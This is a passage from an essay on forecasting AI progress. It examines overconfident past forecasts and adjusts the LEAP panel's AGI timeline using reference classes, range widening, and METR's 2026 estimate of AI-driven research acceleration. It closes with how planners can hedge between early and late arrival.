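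The mathematics forecasts failed partly because Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. This theory was reasonable, and there was little evidence against it in 2025. Extending the benchmark trend more carefully would not have tested it, because the trend measured only the ability to solve problems with known answers.

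### Ranges that were too narrow from the start

Forecasters could have been less surprised if they had given wider ranges. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his personal website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and asked for a 90% range for many of the answers. Before any of the outcomes were known, Carlini (2025) showed that these ranges were too narrow.

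For one question, respondents gave ranges for the share of other participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest by 2027. Many of the ranges didn't overlap, and no single value fell inside more than half of them. Whatever the result, at least half of the ranges will miss it, whereas only about one in ten would if respondents were well calibrated.

Carlini found the same overconfidence across the survey, both among people who expected AI to transform everything and among those who expected it to fizzle out. This is stronger evidence than a poor result on one question, which even a well-calibrated group can get because everyone is forecasting the same event. Some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. On the programming question, a few gave ranges entirely below 50%, although Carlini thought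 an existing model could probably already beat half the field.

The respondents didn't need to be so precise, because anyone unsure about the contest could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain to be right.

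## What the record implies for panels forecasting AI timelines

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its members when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. Nobody can score their answers yet, so any correction has to be based on other forecasts that turned out wrong.

The question defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%,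 with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% removes that assumption.

| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057, so the panel's P50 date is about seven years later than its headline date. These figures are rough because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 30% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The product of the medians is 40%, but the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 45%, 24% and 45%, with a median of 45%.

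The definition also affects the date. It is easier to meet than the definition of high-level machine intelligence because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. But a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date, and a system that a company keeps for its own use doesn't count.

### Correcting the date

The argument for correcting the panel's date has three premises:

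- Past forecasts erred consistently in one direction.
- A forecast of AGI is similar enough to share that error.
- The panel has not already allowed for it.

The second premise matters most, because the correction depends heavily on the reference class. The panel's median implies a wait of 24 years from 2026. If we treat AGI like a British rail project that overruns, we multiply the wait by 1.4 and get about 2060. If AI progresses twice as fast as the panel expects, we multiply by 0.5 and get 2038. Both dates are illustrations, and the 1.4 comes from costs, not delays.

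Adjusting forecasts for other past errors gives different dates. For example, the AI Futures Project estimated in July 2026 that events had moved at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

| Past error carried over to AGI | Multiply the wait by | Illustrative median year |
|---|---|---|
| British rail costs, 40% over the estimate | 1.4 | 2060 |
| *AI 2027*, events at 75% of the predicted pace | 1.33 | 2058 |
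| Progress twice as fast as forecast | 0.5 | 2038 |
| Wind costs, 15 years' expected fall in five | 0.33 | 2034 |
| FrontierMath, five years' expected gain in about one | 0.2 | 2031 |

Reclassifying a metro as a tunnel changes its budget, but for AI timelines the choice of reference class changes even the direction of the correction. The rail projects took many years but had nothing to do with AI. FrontierMath is about AI, but it is a single benchmark and one of the LEAP panel's worst misses. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than the panel did, so its errors don't transfer to the panel. The closest class is the panel's own resolved forecasts, which were mostly too slow, but none of them looked more than a few years ahead.

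The panel's answers also give some evidence of whether it has already allowed for past errors. In the same survey, the median expert expected the task time horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is a doubling about every seven months, close to the historical average of 210 days that Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives for METR's tests. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030.

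A gap of more than two years suggests that the panel hadn't updated its longer-range forecasts to match its shorter-range ones, though the two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Todd, whose forecasts of AI capabilities were often too slow, expected leading AI companies to have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, but now thinks this may be too high. If a panel has already adjusted its forecasts, halving its predicted wait would correct the same error twice, like adding an uplift to a cost estimate that already includes contingency.

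### Widening the range

There is a better case for widening the panel's range than for moving its median, because experts in very different fields have given ranges that were too narrow. One way to widen a range is to stretch each wait away from the median wait:

new wait = median wait × (old wait ÷ median wait)^k

k = (standard deviations a range should span) ÷ (standard deviations it did span)

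Using ratios keeps the new wait above zero. The choice of k depends on how often similar ranges contained the outcome. Software professionals' 90% ranges contained the actual effort about 65% of the time. In a normal distribution, the middle 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre and the middle 65% extends 0.935, so k is 1.645 / 0.935, or 1.76.

The panel's lower quartile moves from 13 years away to 24 × (13 ÷ 24)^1.76, or about 8 years, and its upper quartile moves from 39 years away to 24 × (39 ÷ 24)^1.76, or about 56 years. The middle half of the range widens from 2039–2065 to 2034–2082. The median is still 2050, but the date with a 20% overall chance is now five years earlier.

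If the curve keeps roughly the same shape, nearly a fifth of it now falls after 2100, although the panel's dates assumed that AGI arrives before then. Anyone using the curve would have to cut it off at 2100 or lower the 80%.

A k taken from programming tasks is only a placeholder for one based on the panel's own record. LEAP's organisers could calculate the panel's k from its resolved questions, as long as there are enough that don't all depend on the same AI models.

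### The case for earlier dates

The simplest reason to expect AGI earlier is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But their errors are correlated, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. If n forecasts all have the same correlation ρ with each other, they carry as much information about the average error as this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

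If the errors in twenty forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent forecasts. Faster-than-expected improvement in language models could make all twenty forecasts too late, just as one oil crisis affected four Swedish power stations.

Defenders of earlier dates can reply that the shared cause also affects AGI. If forecasters keep underestimating how quickly language models improve, and AGI will come from similar models, the error is relevant even if it happened only once. This is fair, but it depends on the faster improvement continuing, and the old errors can't show that it will.

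A newer argument is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR published an assessment of this in November 2026, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

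If the panel assumed the old pace, and every developer reached and kept this faster pace, the 24-year wait would fall to about 13 years. Further acceleration would shorten it more. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

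The measurement is shaky, however. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including other developers' models gives 1.4 times, which would put the panel's median at about 2043. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The panel answered about six months after the acceleration began, so some members may already have taken it into account.

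In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration, despite having largely agreed with METR a few weeks earlier. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model in which growing that computing power at twice the usual rate speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, with no extra help from AI.

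Tadepalli also distrusts what researchers say about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that AI makes people work about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12.

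This is a strong objection to the 12-fold figure but a weaker one to METR's overall estimate. OpenAI asked researchers to compare its newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave. Even if we accept both of Tadepalli's figures and multiply them, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast as before. That matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below its estimate for Anthropic.

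The cause of the acceleration affects how long it will last. More computing power requires more money and electricity, so its growth will eventually slow. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI could speed up progress further.

### Why the record may not carry over

The scored AI forecasts covered at most about three years, while the panel's median is 24 years away. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views about risks by 2100. Longer records also include predictions that were too early, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

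One approach is to divide a long-range forecast into shorter-range milestones. If AI reaches the early milestones years sooner than forecast, the later ones should arrive sooner too. This inference holds only if the milestones are steps towards AGI. A benchmark that AI passes early may have been easier than it looked, in which case AGI is as far off as previously thought.

The difference between benchmarks and whole jobs is a more serious problem. LEAP's definition requires AI to do 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every office occupation, including tasks with no answer key. Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI late often accept that AI will automate AI research. But they doubt that the resulting AI could quickly master other work, because it would need data from fields where collecting data is slow. METR's report covers only AI research, so it can't settle this disagreement.

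In 2025 Todd suspected a similar gap in mathematics, between solving set problems and having new ideas, but AI crossed it within about a year. An AI that is better than any human researcher might also find ways to learn other jobs from less data. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, whereas nobody can quickly check whether a company's reorganisation was wise. The breakthrough in mathematics is therefore good evidence for fields where answers are quick to check, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the definition.

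Slow adoption is another reason for caution, since AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. It matters less for LEAP's question, which requires only that someone sells such a system, not that many employers use it. It could still delay the date if developers need data from real workplaces, or if panel members won't agree that AGI exists until they see its effects. Slow adoption matters much more to a finance ministry that uses the AGI date to predict when income tax revenue will fall.

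The record gives some support for moving the panel's median earlier, mainly because the panel has underestimated how fast AI would improve, and even its forecasts for 2026 implied faster progress than its date for eight-hour tasks. The record doesn't justify a precise multiplier. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether fast progress in AI research will carry over to ordinary jobs, and past forecasting errors provide little evidence about that.

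### How quickly forecasters change their minds

LEAP's members have changed their views slowly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% gave a second answer within one level of their first on the ten-level scale. Another 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts much faster. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged that such AI would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate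 slowdown. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

Others also brought their dates forward that month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

These revisions are hard to compare. LEAP's scale measures impact and can't be converted into years, and its second survey closed months before METR's report. The groups also forecast different milestones, and some give medians while others give the most likely year. For example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave their most likely year for AGI in *AI 2027*, so comparing that year with a later median would exaggerate how much their forecast had changed.

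Even so, the groups clearly disagree. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The median LEAP expert's forecast implies only about a 20% chance of a less demanding milestone by 2039.

### When a revision shows learning

A large revision can be a sensible response to important news, or it can show that the earlier forecast was overconfident. It's easier to tell which if the forecaster said beforehand what would change their mind. In Redwood Research's August 2025 update, for example, the author had thought that very fast progress in 2025 might take the task time horizon at 50% success to eight hours by August. This didn't happen, so the author lowered the estimated probability of fully automated AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

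The update cited its evidence and rightly moved the near date more than the far one. But if METR is right, progress at Anthropic began to accelerate two months later, so the revision may have gone in the wrong direction even though it was well reasoned.

The AI Futures Project's revision looks more like a correction of overconfidence. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

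A sound model will meet a 4% surprise about one time in 25, so bad luck is possible. But suppose we had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given this speed-up a 30% chance. The chance that the model is wrong then rises to:

(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 65%

Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion. One of their new forecasts keeps the old model and discards simulated futures that don't match METR's estimate. Its median is February 2027. If the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may match for the wrong reasons. Their simpler extrapolations mostly range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They could also have doubted the measurement more, since METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were only 1.3.

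Some of the November revisions probably came later than they should have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that METR largely confirmed what the companies had been saying for months, so people who changed their minds dramatically should have made much of that change earlier. But Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

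With enough resolved questions, an organiser can test for both faults. Forecasters who use evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. The squared changes in their probability, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up on average to p × (1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 25%, the total should average about 0.19.

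If the probability moves to 15% and then to 60%, the squared changes already total 0.21 before anyone knows the outcome. One such case proves little, but a group that exceeds the expected total across many unrelated questions is overreacting to news. If its probabilities keep moving in the same direction and the total falls short, it is reacting too slowly. This test could show whether small revisions in LEAP's monthly surveys reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

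### Planning for early and late dates

Anyone relying on a panel should ask for its full probability distribution, including the chance that AGI never arrives. The same answers can be reported as "AGI in 2050" or "a 40% chance by 2050", which suggest very different plans. The user should also ask how much the experts disagree, since a panel split between 2030 and 2070 can have the same average as one that agrees on 2050.

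Organisers should show a baseline next to each forecast. For the task time horizon, the baseline could be the dates when it would reach eight hours if it kept growing at its historical rate and at its recent one. Experts could still forecast a later date, but they would have to explain why they expected a slowdown.

Interim questions are most useful when forecasters with competing views disagree about the answer. Another mathematics benchmark would do little to distinguish people who expect AGI in 2028 from those who expect it in 2050, because both groups now expect AI to be good at mathematics. A better question is whether AI will meet LEAP's standard in one ordinary office occupation, such as auditing, by the end of 2028.

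Suppose this has a 90% chance of happening if the early view is right and a 15% chance if the late view is right, and a planner starts out thinking the two views equally likely. If it happens, the chance that the early view is right rises to 86%. If it doesn't, that chance falls to about 11%. The planner would learn more from this question than from the panel's next median.

Planning for the arrival of AGI is harder than setting a P80 budget, because both early and late arrival can cause harm. Governments may not have safeguards ready if AGI comes early, and a health service that stopped training radiologists will be short of them if it comes late. Planners therefore need an early date and a late one, each with a confidence level that depends on how much harm an error would do.

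A safeguard that costs 10 million and would prevent a loss of 100 million if AGI arrives by 2034 would be worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. The panel's original distribution puts that chance at roughly 9%, if its lower tail has the shape assumed above, so a planner using it would narrowly decide against the safeguard. The widened distribution puts it at about 20%, so the safeguard would clearly be worth buying, even though the median is still 2050.

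Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes plenty of time or has no fallback if events take longer. A government could act like an owner who gives the project manager a P50 budget and holds back the rest. It could pay now for safeguards that take years to build, but wait until an interim question resolves in favour of the early view before introducing expensive measures that can be put in place quickly. It should keep training radiologists in the meantime.
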